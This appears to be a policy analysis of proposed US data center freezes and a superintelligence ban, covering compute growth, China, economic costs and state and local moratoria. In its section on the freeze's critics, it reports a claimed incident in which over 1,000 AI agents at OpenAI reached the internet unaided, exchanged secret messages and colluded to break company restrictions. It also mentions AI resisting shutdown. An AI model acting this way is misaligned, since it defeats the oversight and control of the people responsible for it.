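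In the scenario above, a freeze that still allowed chip replacement would cut compute growth from about 1.4 doublings a year to 0.4. Under the rule, AI would advance at a little over a quarter of its normal speed, so a doubling that now takes seven months would take about two years. Without chip replacement, progress would slow toward a standstill.

The rule assumes that more researchers, human or artificial, can't make up for a shortage of chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) casts doubt on that assumption. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants AI development to stop, so the finding is unwelcome to him. He listed 36 innovations used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models of their time, and estimated the computing power needed to develop each. Researchers could have produced about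 half of them with no more than eight H100s, Nvidia's standard AI chip of 2023. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, was developed on a single machine with eight much older chips.

The hardware used to develop a typical AI innovation has been roughly doubling every year. If that continued, it would reach about 1,000 H100 chips in 2028. But OpenAI alone had the equivalent of 1.7 million at the end of 2025, and a construction freeze would not take away any of them.

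Barnett's method underestimates how much compute research takes, as he acknowledges. It counts the experiments in the published paper but not earlier failed attempts or later, larger tests. It also leaves out private work at the leading companies, which use far more compute. According to Epoch AI, most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than to the final training of its models. The company would be unlikely to use so much compute for research if eight chips were enough.

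In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tested whether research labor can substitute for compute, using data on four leading AI developers from 2014 to 2024. One version of their analysis found that it can, but the other, which accounted for the growing size of the best models, found that labor and compute are each of little use without the other.

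A freeze can therefore delay AI by anywhere from a few months to most of the freeze's length. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports that published estimates of algorithmic progress range from a 3-fold to a 60-fold yearly drop in the compute needed for a given ability. The table below applies both figures, and the rule from Whitfill and colleagues, to the two-year scenario. It measures progress in "effective compute", which is raw compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms.

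| How algorithms improve | Delay if owners replace chips | Delay if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Only as fast as compute for experiments grows | 17 months | Up to 24 months |
| 3 times a year, whatever happens to compute | 8 months | 11 months |
| 60 times a year, whatever happens to compute | 3 months | 5 months |

The actual delay probably falls between those in the top two rows, because experiments need compute but companies would still have a great deal of it. That suggests a two-year freeze would delay AI by roughly 8 to 20 months, not counting any attempts to get around it.

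AI that does AI research could shorten the delay. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently been doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If agents can find better algorithms faster than people do, progress would depend less on new data centers. But the agents need chips too, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that slow growth in the compute available to run them could limit what more capable models contribute to research. Companies would then have to choose between running agents for their researchers and running them for customers.

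### Taking compute from customers, or building abroad

The easiest way for an AI company to get around a freeze is to move computing power from serving customers to research. In 2025, OpenAI divided its compute about equally between the two. Moving all of it to research would have doubled its research compute at once. OpenAI was quadrupling its compute every year, so the same increase would otherwise have taken about six months of growth.

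Leading developers could also take over chips that other companies use. The five that Epoch AI tracks (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, now called SpaceXAI) together had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of roughly 16 million in operation worldwide. The rest ran smaller companies' models, recommendation systems, image generators and other software. If the five had taken over all the remaining chips, they would have gained another eight months of growth at OpenAI's pace.

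In practice, the leading developers could get only part of this gain. They need revenue from customers to pay for the chips, and Meta would not readily give up the systems that choose what people see on Instagram. The leading developers have probably already made some of the gain since 2025, as they have been growing faster than the industry. Still, even half the gain would let them keep up their normal growth for the first several months of a freeze.

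Other users would feel the shortage sooner. By May 2026, the price of renting AI chips had risen about 30 percent since the start of the year, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* forecasts that in a shortage, companies that can pay will get the best models while everyday users move to smaller, cheaper ones. A construction halt would therefore probably limit the widespread use of AI before it limited the most advanced research. That would address Sanders's concern about jobs much better than his concern about humanity losing control of AI.

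Companies could also build abroad. Countries other than the United States have received about 28 percent of AI compute since 2022, so they would have to take in about three and a half times as much as they do now to absorb all the new chips. They could not do that in the first year, since even fast builders need more than a few months to put up a large site and connect it to power, but they might absorb a good part of the chips within two or three years. The Moratorium Act's export ban is meant to prevent this. Without the ban, the freeze would increasingly move AI construction abroad instead of stopping it.

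### Why people who want AI slowed disagree about buildings

Some advocates of slowing AI want to target data centers because a government can find them. A large data center needs land, a power line and months of visible construction, while a new algorithm fits on a laptop. Epoch AI, a private research group, uses satellite images and permits to track 86 sites that hold an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute. A government could do much better by using inspectors and subpoenas. A regulator would also have few owners to deal with, since five American companies held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

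Others think a construction freeze restricts the wrong thing, because it would block a new data center for image generators but let OpenAI train a dangerous model in an existing one. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic each had more than a million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, enough for dozens of simultaneous training runs the size of GPT-4's, according to Epoch AI.

Sanders's own examples support this criticism. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by his office, he describes an incident in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. The incident, which OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice, happened in data centers that had already been built. The Moratorium Act's findings also cite a call by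 the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to prohibit the development of superintelligence. That call concerned models, as did Representative Ansari's November call for a pause.

Many researchers who see compute as a useful way to control AI would instead have governments track chips, require developers to report large training runs, and ban runs above some size. Barnett discusses limits on the number of operations a developer may perform and the number of chips it may own, enforced through a central registry and devices that verify a chip's location. Such limits could apply to existing sites and would leave ordinary data centers alone, but compliance would be harder to check than with a halt to construction.

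Better algorithms would gradually weaken all these controls. If the compute needed for a dangerous model fell by a factor of three each year, a training run that now takes 100,000 chips would take about 400 in five years, few enough to hide in an ordinary office building. *The Closing Window* warns that controls based on compute would probably become unworkable eventually, for example if one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Advocates can cite this as a reason to restrict compute soon, while that still works, or as a reason not to rely on restricting it. Barnett favors combining limits on compute with other measures, such as legal restrictions.

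Some environmental campaigners now also want more than a construction halt. *Beyond a moratorium* (2026), published by Resilience, a program of the nonprofit Post Carbon Institute, proposes a "Limits to AI Act" to contain AI's threats to people and nature.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders has also sought to restrict AI directly. On 3 September 2026 he and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, and they unveiled it later that month. Casar said advanced AI was "less regulated than the average food truck." Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

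The bill would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. A system also counts if it can plan and carry out the "disempowerment of humanity", for instance by overthrowing the American government.

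The word "matches" makes the ban much broader than its name suggests. Most people in the field would call a system that only equals humans artificial general intelligence, or AGI. OpenAI released a model called Astra on the day Sanders announced the bill, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If Astra does qualify, the bill could ban a product already on sale. The sponsors may not have intended the ban to be this broad, because the press release from Sanders's office refers instead to systems that "surpass human intelligence".

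The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Cabinet-level agency had safety rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would monitor the most powerful systems from development onward and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting a shutdown command. It would also oversee the destruction of any superintelligence.

| | Moratorium Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
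|---|---|---|
| What it forbids | Building or upgrading AI data centers | Superintelligence permanently, and advanced AI development for a time |
| What companies could still do | Train and run any model in existing data centers | Build data centers and run permitted models |
| What ends the halt | Congress passes the listed laws and expressly ends it | A new regulator has rules and a review process in place |
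| Penalties | None specified | Up to 20 years in prison, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies |
| Other countries | No exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws | A policy of seeking international agreements, with export controls as one tool |

The ban addresses loss of control far more directly than the construction halt does. It would do nothing about higher electricity bills, and little about job losses from AI that companies already sell. It is also harder to enforce, because a forbidden training run looks from outside like any other work in a data center. Inspectors would need to know where the chips are and have access to the companies' records and computers.

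The law's pause also has no fixed end, because development could not resume until the agency had written its rules. A president who opposed the law could delay appointing the agency's leaders, but that would prolong the pause. A president who wanted AI companies to move quickly would therefore have a reason to set the agency up and have it approve models freely.

### The argument about China

Opponents in both parties say a halt would let China overtake the United States. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said a moratorium "would be idiocy" and would simply mean that China moved faster, according to NOTUS. *Bernie Sanders and AOC launch bill to ban new data-center construction* (Daly, 2026) reports that Interior Secretary Doug Burgum compared a moratorium to waving a "surrender flag". Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, refused to "help hand the lead in AI to China."

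The United States has about seven times as much compute as China. If American compute stopped growing and China's kept growing 2.6 times a year, China would catch up in about two years. But China could not grow that fast with only its own chips. Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, and that figure could fall to about 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips. Smuggled chips may make up a third of China's total. How long the American lead lasted would therefore depend mostly on how well export controls worked.

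The American lead is much smaller in what the models can do. According to Epoch AI, the best freely downloadable model for cybersecurity tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, is six to seven months behind the best closed models. That strengthens Warner's argument, because American developers could lose their lead in some fields if a freeze delayed them by a year. It also weakens the argument for the freeze. If Chinese developers can stay this close with far fewer chips, perhaps partly by learning from American models, then compute limits progress less than Sanders's argument requires.

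Sanders responds that other countries should stop too. The superintelligence bill would make it American policy to seek this through international agreements, cooperation with allies and export controls. The Moratorium Act's export ban is meant to pressure other countries into stopping. Sanders also argues that the companies are losing control of their own systems. If so, a country that built superintelligence first could not use it as a weapon, and being first would not protect anyone.

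That argument is persuasive about superintelligence but less so about weaker systems. A model that finds security flaws or plans military operations can be very useful to the government that controls it, long before there is a risk of it escaping anyone's control. Neither of Sanders's bills requires China to agree first, although Hassabis and Amodei had made such an agreement their condition for slowing down.

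A joint halt to construction would at least be easier to verify than a joint ban on certain models. Each government could watch the other's building sites by satellite, but would need much more intrusive inspections to learn what the computers inside were doing. Epoch AI has already estimated that Huawei's large data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, xAI's site in Tennessee.

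## What a halt would cost the economy

In October 2026, companies were spending on data center construction in the United States at a rate of $105.2 billion a year, nearly double the rate of a year earlier (Peck, 2026, *Data center boom stays red-hot*). The figure is the Census Bureau's estimate of one month's spending, seasonally adjusted and stated as a yearly rate. Judging by the bureau's totals for September, data centers account for about an eighth of private construction spending other than housing. The $105.2 billion includes ordinary data centers, which the Moratorium Act would mostly leave alone, but AI data centers probably account for most of the growth.

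Anirban Basu, chief economist of the trade group Associated Builders and Contractors, expects already approved projects to sustain the boom for "the next few quarters", according to Peck. The bill has no exemption for work under way, so it would stop many of those projects too.

### Why the largest companies' spending is so much higher

*Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI, expect to make up to $828 billion in capital investments in 2026. Amazon's share, $220 billion, is more than twice the annual rate of spending on all American data center construction. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the total without SpaceX at $720 billion to $740 billion.

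The gap exists mainly because the Census figure covers buildings but not the computers in them. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) puts the cost of a 200 MW campus for training AI at roughly $8.2 billion, about two-thirds of it for computing equipment. The companies' figures also cover spending worldwide, including on things that have little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses and SpaceX's rockets.

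Much of the equipment in data centers comes from abroad, especially Taiwan. A halt would therefore cut foreign factories' income more than American factories', although Nvidia and other American chip designers would also lose sales.

### Furman's estimate

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, estimates how much of the AI boom shows up in American gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces. He begins with spending on computers, communications equipment and data center construction, and measures how far it has risen above its trend from 2015 to 2022. The excess appeared in mid-2024 and reached 1.3 percent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026.

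If a company spends $100 on a data center and $75 of that buys foreign equipment, investment rises by $100 but GDP rises by only $25, because statisticians subtract imports. Furman assumes that imports make up 75 percent of the extra spending overall, with shares of close to 90 percent for computers, 80 percent for communications equipment and about 10 percent for construction. That leaves roughly 0.3 percent of GDP in extra American production.

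Furman then puts the extra spending into FRB/US, a model of the economy that the Federal Reserve's staff use for forecasting. In the model, the people who earn money from the boom spend some of it, which adds to GDP, while the Federal Reserve raises interest rates to contain inflation, which holds back homebuilding and other investment. These two effects nearly cancel out. By the third quarter of 2026, the model puts GDP about 0.3 percent higher than it would have been without the boom, or around $100 billion a year, and the unemployment rate about 0.1 percentage point lower.

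The last step adds the effect of rising share prices on spending. Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT appeared, and people who own shares tend to spend more when their shares go up. With this effect included, GDP was about 0.6 percent higher and unemployment about 0.3 percentage points lower.

These numbers are far smaller than the ones people often quote. In 2025, Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software had accounted for 92 percent of GDP growth in the first half of that year (Fortune, 2025), but that figure counted the investment without subtracting imports. He also warned that without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would have brought growth elsewhere, perhaps half as much as the boom did. The headline of Columbia Business School's *The data center dilemma* still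 says the country might be "in a recession" without data centers, which is very unlikely on Furman's newer estimate.

### What a sudden stop would do

In the Federal Reserve's FRB/US model, if the boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. The economist Jason Furman describes this as "nothing resembling a recession".

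A freeze would also cost the country future growth. If spending stayed at its projected level for the end of 2026, the buildout alone would raise GDP by about 0.45 percent by the end of 2028. If spending instead kept growing by half a percent of GDP a year, the gain would be 0.7 percent, or more than $200 billion a year. These figures are better for judging a freeze that Congress enacted in 2027.

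Other builders would make up some of the loss. Over the past year, spending on nonresidential construction other than data centers and power fell 13 percent after adjusting for costs, and factory construction fell 22 percent. *Construction spending spiked on data centers in October, fell for manufacturing* (Obando, 2026) quotes Ken Simonson, chief economist of the Associated General Contractors of America, describing other projects as "being held back." A freeze would release electricians and equipment for other projects, and interest rates would probably fall. But it would not rescue a factory project that had stalled for lack of customers, so other sectors are unlikely to fill the whole gap.

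Furman leaves out any productivity gain from AI because he considers the signs so far "debatable and not large". Federal Reserve economists reached a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). In a freeze of several years, the omitted gain could matter more than everything in the model. Suppose AI would otherwise raise American output by half a percent a year. If a two-year freeze delayed AI by 8 to 20 months, output would end up 0.3 to 0.8 percent lower than without the freeze, a loss as large as the whole buildout's contribution so far. The loss would be larger if AI raised output faster, though people who expect AI to put millions out of work may still welcome the delay.

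The model is also a poor guide to a financial panic. Its equations are based on decades of data in which Congress never shut down construction in an industry this large. In a panic, a wave of defaults could do more harm than the lost spending. Even without one, a large enough fall in share prices would hurt the economy. In *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending*, a presentation from the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute, Bivens supposes that share prices fall by a quarter relative to earnings. Households would lose about $10 trillion and cut spending by about 2 cents per dollar lost, a total of $200 billion, or around 0.65 percent of GDP.

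### The market fall of 5 November

Share prices fell sharply on 5 November, two days after the election. The S&P 500 index of large companies lost 4.4 percent, according to KIRO 7's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026). The Nasdaq Composite, which contains more technology companies, lost 5.5 percent and the Dow Jones 3.4 percent, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Stocks Erase Midterm Gains* (2026). Chipmakers did worst, with their main index down as much as 11.2 percent during the day.

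Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) gives fear of what Democrats would do to data center construction as one reason tech stocks fell. It also mentions higher interest rates, doubts about whether AI spending would pay off, and trouble raising money at "neoclouds", smaller companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius that borrow heavily to build data centers and rent them out. A report that Microsoft was tightening oversight of some neocloud projects came out at about the same time.

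The timing supports more than one explanation. Associated Press' *A wipeout for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) reports that technology shares had already fallen on the day after the election, while the market as a whole had its best day in three months, which suggests that the result worried investors in AI in particular. But shares in CoreWeave and Nebius had lost at least half their value since 6 October, and companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion on 30 October, before anyone knew the result. The Nasdaq recovered 264 points, or about 1 percent, on 6 November, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Adds 264 Points as Tech Stocks Rebound*.

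The fall in tech stocks is a poor guide to what the Moratorium Act would cost, because the bill had been public since March, President Trump could veto it, and analysts were thinking mostly about the states. In *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, Oreskovic (2026) quotes the analyst Dan Ives, who expected at least 10 percent of 800 to 1,000 planned AI data centers to disappear and named Texas as a particular problem. Ives still expected the big technology companies to invest more than $1 trillion in 2027. UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses could put around 30 percent of the capacity due in 2028 at risk. A national freeze would put nearly all of it at risk, so investors would probably have sold far more if they had believed the bill would pass.

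### Construction jobs and permanent jobs

A data center employs many people while it is going up and few afterwards.

| Project | Construction workers at the peak | Permanent jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, Richland Parish, Louisiana (2024 plan) | 5,000 | 500 |
| Microsoft, Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin | More than 3,000 | About 500, later 800 |
| Typical large building in Virginia | 1,500 | 50 |

The first two rows are forecasts the companies made while seeking public support. The Virginia figures come from the legislature's research staff, who found that the peak workforce is on site for only about a year and that about half of the permanent workers are contractors. Meta initially planned to spend $10 billion in Louisiana, or $20 million per permanent job.

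Data centers create few lasting jobs for the money spent on them, as supporters of a halt point out, but a halt would first affect the many temporary jobs in building them. The United States has a little over 8 million construction workers, and data centers make up nearly 5 percent of construction spending. If data center construction employs as many people per dollar as other construction, about 400,000 jobs depend on it. The true number is probably lower, because generators, chillers and switchgear take up so much of the cost. A job that lasts a year is normal in construction, and an electrician who moves from one data center to the next has steady work as long as companies keep building them.

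The building trades unions, which represent electricians, pipefitters, ironworkers and others, have generally supported data centers. The Moratorium Act puts Sanders, usually a close ally of organized labor, at odds with them. The bill promises union jobs and project labor agreements at sites built after the freeze, but union members would first lose their current work for an unknown period. That is a bad deal for a union that already has thousands of members on data center sites. It might appeal more to unions in parts of the South where contractors mostly hire nonunion workers, although even there a union could press for the same terms without a freeze.

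### Local taxes and state subsidies

Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry association, warned after the election that communities could miss out on tax revenue and payments from technology companies, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026). The loss would be serious for a few places, such as Loudoun County, Virginia, where data centers supplied almost a third of local revenue in the 2023 budget year.

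Existing data centers would keep paying taxes during a freeze, but Loudoun County, Virginia, gets much of its money from a tax on the computers inside them. Those computers lose value within a few years. If the ban on upgrading stopped owners from replacing their chips, the county's revenue would shrink even if no data center closed.

State governments often lose money on data centers. Virginia's sales tax exemption for them cost about $928 million in the 2023 budget year. Good Jobs First, a research group critical of corporate subsidies, found that Texas raised its estimate of its exemption's cost for one year from $130 million to $1 billion in under two years. Wisconsin's governor-elect, David Crowley, wants to abolish that state's exemption. A county can therefore gain from a data center while the state as a whole does not, and the national tax revenue figures the industry cites usually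 don't show this.

States offer these exemptions largely to outbid one another. A freeze would end the bidding, but so would a federal rule against accepting such subsidies, and under that rule counties could keep collecting property taxes. The bill makes such a rule one of its conditions for lifting the freeze.

### Whether cloud services would run short

The Data Center Coalition has also warned that a moratorium would lead to rationing of cloud services, the storage and computing that businesses rent over the internet. Capacity is already tight. In October, Microsoft cut its 2026 investment forecast by $5 billion because other companies delivered data center space late, according to Fitzgerald.

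The warning is credible for AI services, where a freeze would stop nearly all growth in supply. Companies would probably raise prices to ration access and limit heavy users. The warning is less credible for email, websites and hospital records, because anyone could still build an air-cooled data center with ordinary racks. But hospitals and banks that had begun to depend on AI models would pay more.

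### Who gains, and who is borrowing

Sanders objects that the wealth from AI goes to a few owners, and stock market figures so far support this. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, disputes that the boom is only for oligarchs and notes that economists found large gains to ordinary households from the internet and online shopping. The comparison is fair, but those gains depended on almost everyone having cheap access, and a shortage of computing power would make cheap access to AI less likely.

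The stronger economic argument for a halt is that companies may be building too much with borrowed money. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the buildout will take about 3.6 percent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the canal or railroad booms did. In 2026, investment by five of the largest companies was set to exceed the cash from their operations for the first time. More of the money now comes through leases, private lenders and separate companies set up to own a single project, which makes it hard to see who would bear the losses. If demand for AI falls short of expectations, a smaller buildout would leave fewer bad loans.

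An abrupt halt could cause the defaults it was meant to prevent. A half-finished data center earns no rent, but its owner still has to pay interest. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave would be in the most danger. The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default had already reached a record on 5 November. A cap on new lending, or stricter disclosure rules for lenders, would reduce the risk with less damage.

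A freeze would benefit owners of finished data centers, because their customers would have no new ones to move to and rents would rise. The bill is meant to limit the power of a few rich companies, but it would make their existing data centers more valuable unless Congress taxed the extra profit.

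## State and local freezes and the November 2026 ballot measures

Congress has never stopped data center construction, but states, cities and counties have tried to. By June 2026, lawmakers in 14 states had considered a moratorium, according to the Rockefeller Institute (2026), a policy research center at the State University of New York. The minimum size of the data centers covered ranged from 1 MW in Virginia's bill to 100 MW in Oklahoma's and Vermont's, and most of the proposed freezes had a fixed end date. A South Carolina bill more closely resembled Sanders's because it would have blocked local approvals until the legislature adopted a "comprehensive oversight framework". Only the Maine and New York legislatures had passed a freeze by June, and neither bill has become law.

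### Maine's vetoed freeze

Maine's legislature acted first, passing LD 307 in April 2026. The bill would have halted permits for data centers of more than 20 MW until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat who was then running for the US Senate, vetoed it on 24 April. *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*, published by her office, quotes her as calling a moratorium "appropriate" given what massive data centers had done to electricity rates and the environment in other states. She would have signed the bill if it had exempted a $550 million data center project at a closed paper mill in Jay.

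The mill had supplied about 22 percent of Jay's tax base. A boiler exploded there in 2020, and the mill closed in 2023, eliminating hundreds of jobs. After other plans for the site failed, the town spent two years working on the data center, which had a contract and several of its permits by April. Mills expected more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones. That is about $5.5 million of investment per permanent job, compared with $20 million in Meta's original plan for Louisiana. The developers also promised to reuse the mill's buildings, water supply and electrical equipment, which would avoid some of the problems neighbors object to elsewhere.

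Nearly every Democratic legislator had supported the freeze, but its backers were well short of the two-thirds they needed to override the veto, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Mills said she would use an executive order to set up the council the bill had proposed to study data centers. She also signed a separate law that excludes data centers from the state's business tax incentives.

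Like the Maine bill, the Moratorium Act has no exemption for projects in places like Jay, a town that lost its main employer and wants the data center. Many members of Congress represent such places. Maine's legislators could have saved their bill by exempting one project, but Congress would have to exempt a great many.

### New York's freeze on state permits

New York became the first state with a freeze in force on 14 July 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62. The order stops the state's Department of Environmental Conservation from processing certain permits for new or expanding data centers that use, or could use, 50 MW or more. It does not ban construction, although headlines called it a moratorium on data centers. The paused permits are discretionary, meaning that officials must use judgment in granting them. They include permits for wetlands, air pollution, water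 and stormwater, according to *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026), a note by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

A large project can escape the freeze in several ways:

- The department had already declared its permit application complete before the order.
- It needs no discretionary permit from the department. The order leaves local zoning and building permits alone.
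- It is mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. This exemption covers Empire AI, a computing consortium of New York universities.

Almost all commercial projects probably need the department's permits, because large data centers tend to have many diesel generators. A data center proposed near Massena, in the north of the state, would have 316. But a developer could plan a 49 MW site, which could still draw as much power as about 39,000 homes use on average.

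The freeze lasts until another agency, the Department of Public Service, finishes a study of how data centers affect the state. News reports generally give its length as up to a year, but Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the order sets no deadline for the study, so the freeze could run longer. The Moratorium Act also has no fixed end date, but its freeze would be much harder to end because Congress would have to pass a series of difficult laws.

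The study has to cover energy demand, water, air quality, noise and the effects on disadvantaged communities. Randolph (2026) reports in *Why New York State put giant data centers on hold* that the state may struggle to get the figures, since companies often don't publish what a particular site uses. Fengqi You, an energy systems engineer at Cornell University, calls data and transparency "the hardest part". Eric Sjöstedt of Virginia Tech warns against a "blanket solution" because a site's effects depend heavily on its location, power source and cooling.

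The state has kept to its schedule so far. It published a draft plan for the study on 17 September and held a technical conference on 28 October, two months before the deadline. A proposal for connecting large customers to the grid is due by 12 February 2027.

Environmental groups think the state is moving too fast. They complained that the public had 30 days to comment on the draft plan, plus a two-week extension that ended the day after the election, and that the plan deals only with the grid's ability to handle data centers (readMedia's *STOP THE RUSH TO BUILD AI DATA CENTERS!* (2026)). The second complaint seems exaggerated, because the draft plan also covers water supplies, air quality, noise and public health, according to *New York data center review will examine utility costs* (2026), a local news report. The groups may mean that the plan treats these topics too briefly, and New York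 City has made a similar criticism.

State Senator Liz Krueger, Assemblymember Anna Kelles and 54 other legislators have also asked for more time and for public hearings. On 16 November the environmental law group Earthjustice requested a second conference, on renewable energy. It objected that speakers at the first had assumed data centers would run on fossil fuels until 2035 or 2040 (readMedia's *Experts and Advocates Tell Hochul* (2026)). The freeze lasts until the study is finished, so every extra hearing prolongs the freeze. The requests therefore also suit people who want no data centers at all.

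### The stricter New York bill

The New York legislature had passed its own freeze, the Responsible Data Center Development Act, on 4 June, six weeks before Hochul's order. The bill would impose a one-year pause on state environmental permits for data centers of 20 MW or more. By 2 December it was being sent to Hochul, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026).

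The bill is stricter than the order mainly because of its permanent rules, some of which apply to much smaller sites. Under the bill, a facility counts as a data center at 1 MW, and rules on renewable energy and labor begin at 5 MW (DLA Piper, *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York*, 2026). Large data centers would have to get at least a third of their electricity from renewable sources by 2030 (Burns, *Behind the New York data center pause is legislation*, 2026), and some of the rules could affect existing sites.

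The bill is more lenient than the order toward projects already under way, because it exempts any that had started construction. Under the order, a half-built data center could still be waiting for a permit if its application was incomplete in July.

| | Size covered | Projects already under way | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maine's bill (vetoed) | More than 20 MW | No exemption for Jay | November 2027 |
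| New York's order (in force) | 50 MW or more | Exempt if the state permit application was complete | When the state finishes its study |
| New York's bill (awaiting Hochul) | 20 MW or more | Exempt if construction had begun | After one year |
| Moratorium Act | Over 20 MW with dense racks or liquid cooling, or any size if it runs AI at scale | Frozen | When Congress has passed the listed laws and expressly ends it |

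The Senate passed the bill by 44 to 16 and the Assembly by 102 to 39, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Overriding a veto takes 42 senators and 100 Assembly members, so the June majorities would be just large enough. But legislators would have to return and vote before their term ends on 31 December. If they ran out of time, the next legislature could pass the bill again, and the Democrats will have a two-thirds majority in the new Senate.

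### New York projects since July

The freeze has delayed large projects in New York, but developers have kept preparing for them. Plug Power, a hydrogen company, announced a $142 million sale of land to Stream Data Centers around the time Hochul signed the order. Its chief executive said the deal would still go ahead, with a final closing deadline in March (Ashley, *Plug Power announces land sale to Stream Data Centers* (2026)). TeraWulf, a bitcoin mining company that now builds AI data centers, was still promoting a site in Lansing, in the Finger Lakes region, and planned an open house there for 1 December (*New York reviews AI data centers as report warns of a rush* (2026)). Stream and TeraWulf would probably not spend money on these sites if they expected the freeze to become permanent.

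Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) provides a trade-press estimate of the development stopped by the freeze. The Rockefeller Institute describes five proposed sites in the state, at Lysander, Tonawanda, Massena, Ilion and Albany, with a combined demand of about 1,600 MW. The 300 MW Tonawanda site would cost $2 billion, evidently without the computers. At the same cost per megawatt, all five would cost a little under $11 billion, so Bisnow's figure is plausible for buildings alone.

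But some of those projects would not have started by now even without the freeze. In June the Tonawanda project was already on hold because of a backlog at the state's grid operator, and the developer in Albany had not yet applied to the city for permits. By May, developers had asked the grid operator to connect nearly 12,000 MW of data centers, which is as much power as 9.6 million average homes use, in a state with fewer than 8 million households. Many such requests are speculative, so the freeze has probably delayed much less capacity than developers requested.

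### City and county freezes

*Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August 2026, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause data center construction. Denver's mayor announced a pause in February. Local officials mostly adopt these freezes to gain time to write standards for new sites, and seldom begin with a permanent ban. The freezes commonly last six months to a year, though a Maryland county adopted one for two years in July.

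The dispute in Lysander, a town near Syracuse, New York, is typical. A developer proposed a 300 MW data center on a 120-acre campus, and more than 350 residents came to a town board meeting on 7 May. The board voted unanimously for a six-month moratorium. That gave the town time to consider where data centers could go, how much noise they could make, and what the developer should pay for, but left open whether Lysander would accept the project.

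St. Lawrence County, on the Canadian border, shows how hard it can be for a rural area to act together. The Massena data center would sit next to a former Alcoa aluminum plant and draw 635 MW, as much as about 500,000 average homes, in a county of roughly 110,000 people. On 1 June, county legislators declined to pass a moratorium. Instead, they affirmed local control over data centers and urged every municipality to consider its own freeze. Towns and villages generally control zoning in New York, so if Massena refused the project, the county could not easily stop another town from accepting it.

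Moving a project is often expensive, though developers sometimes move a short distance, as one did from Memphis into Mississippi. A former aluminum plant usually has heavy power lines nearby because it needed so much electricity, whereas connecting an empty field in the next town may take years. The projects in Jay, Tonawanda and Ilion would also reuse old industrial sites. A developer facing a six-month freeze at such a site will probably wait, particularly if it has to wait for the grid operator anyway.

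A long freeze or a permanent ban is more likely than a short freeze to drive a project away. It is also more likely to be challenged in court, as the lawsuits against Nashville and Chatham County, North Carolina, suggest.

Local freezes can slow the industry even when no project relocates, because a company that builds in many places has to follow different rules and lobby a different council in each. Aton reports that these differences add time and expense, and that large technology companies find local politics harder to handle than state politics. The companies therefore have a reason to want a single national standard, though not a national freeze.

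### What a national freeze could do that local ones cannot

Whether a local freeze is enough depends on how far the harm spreads. A town can refuse a data center that would be noisy or strain its wells, and its residents lose nothing if the next county allows one. A national freeze would give them little extra protection and would override towns such as Jay that want a data center.

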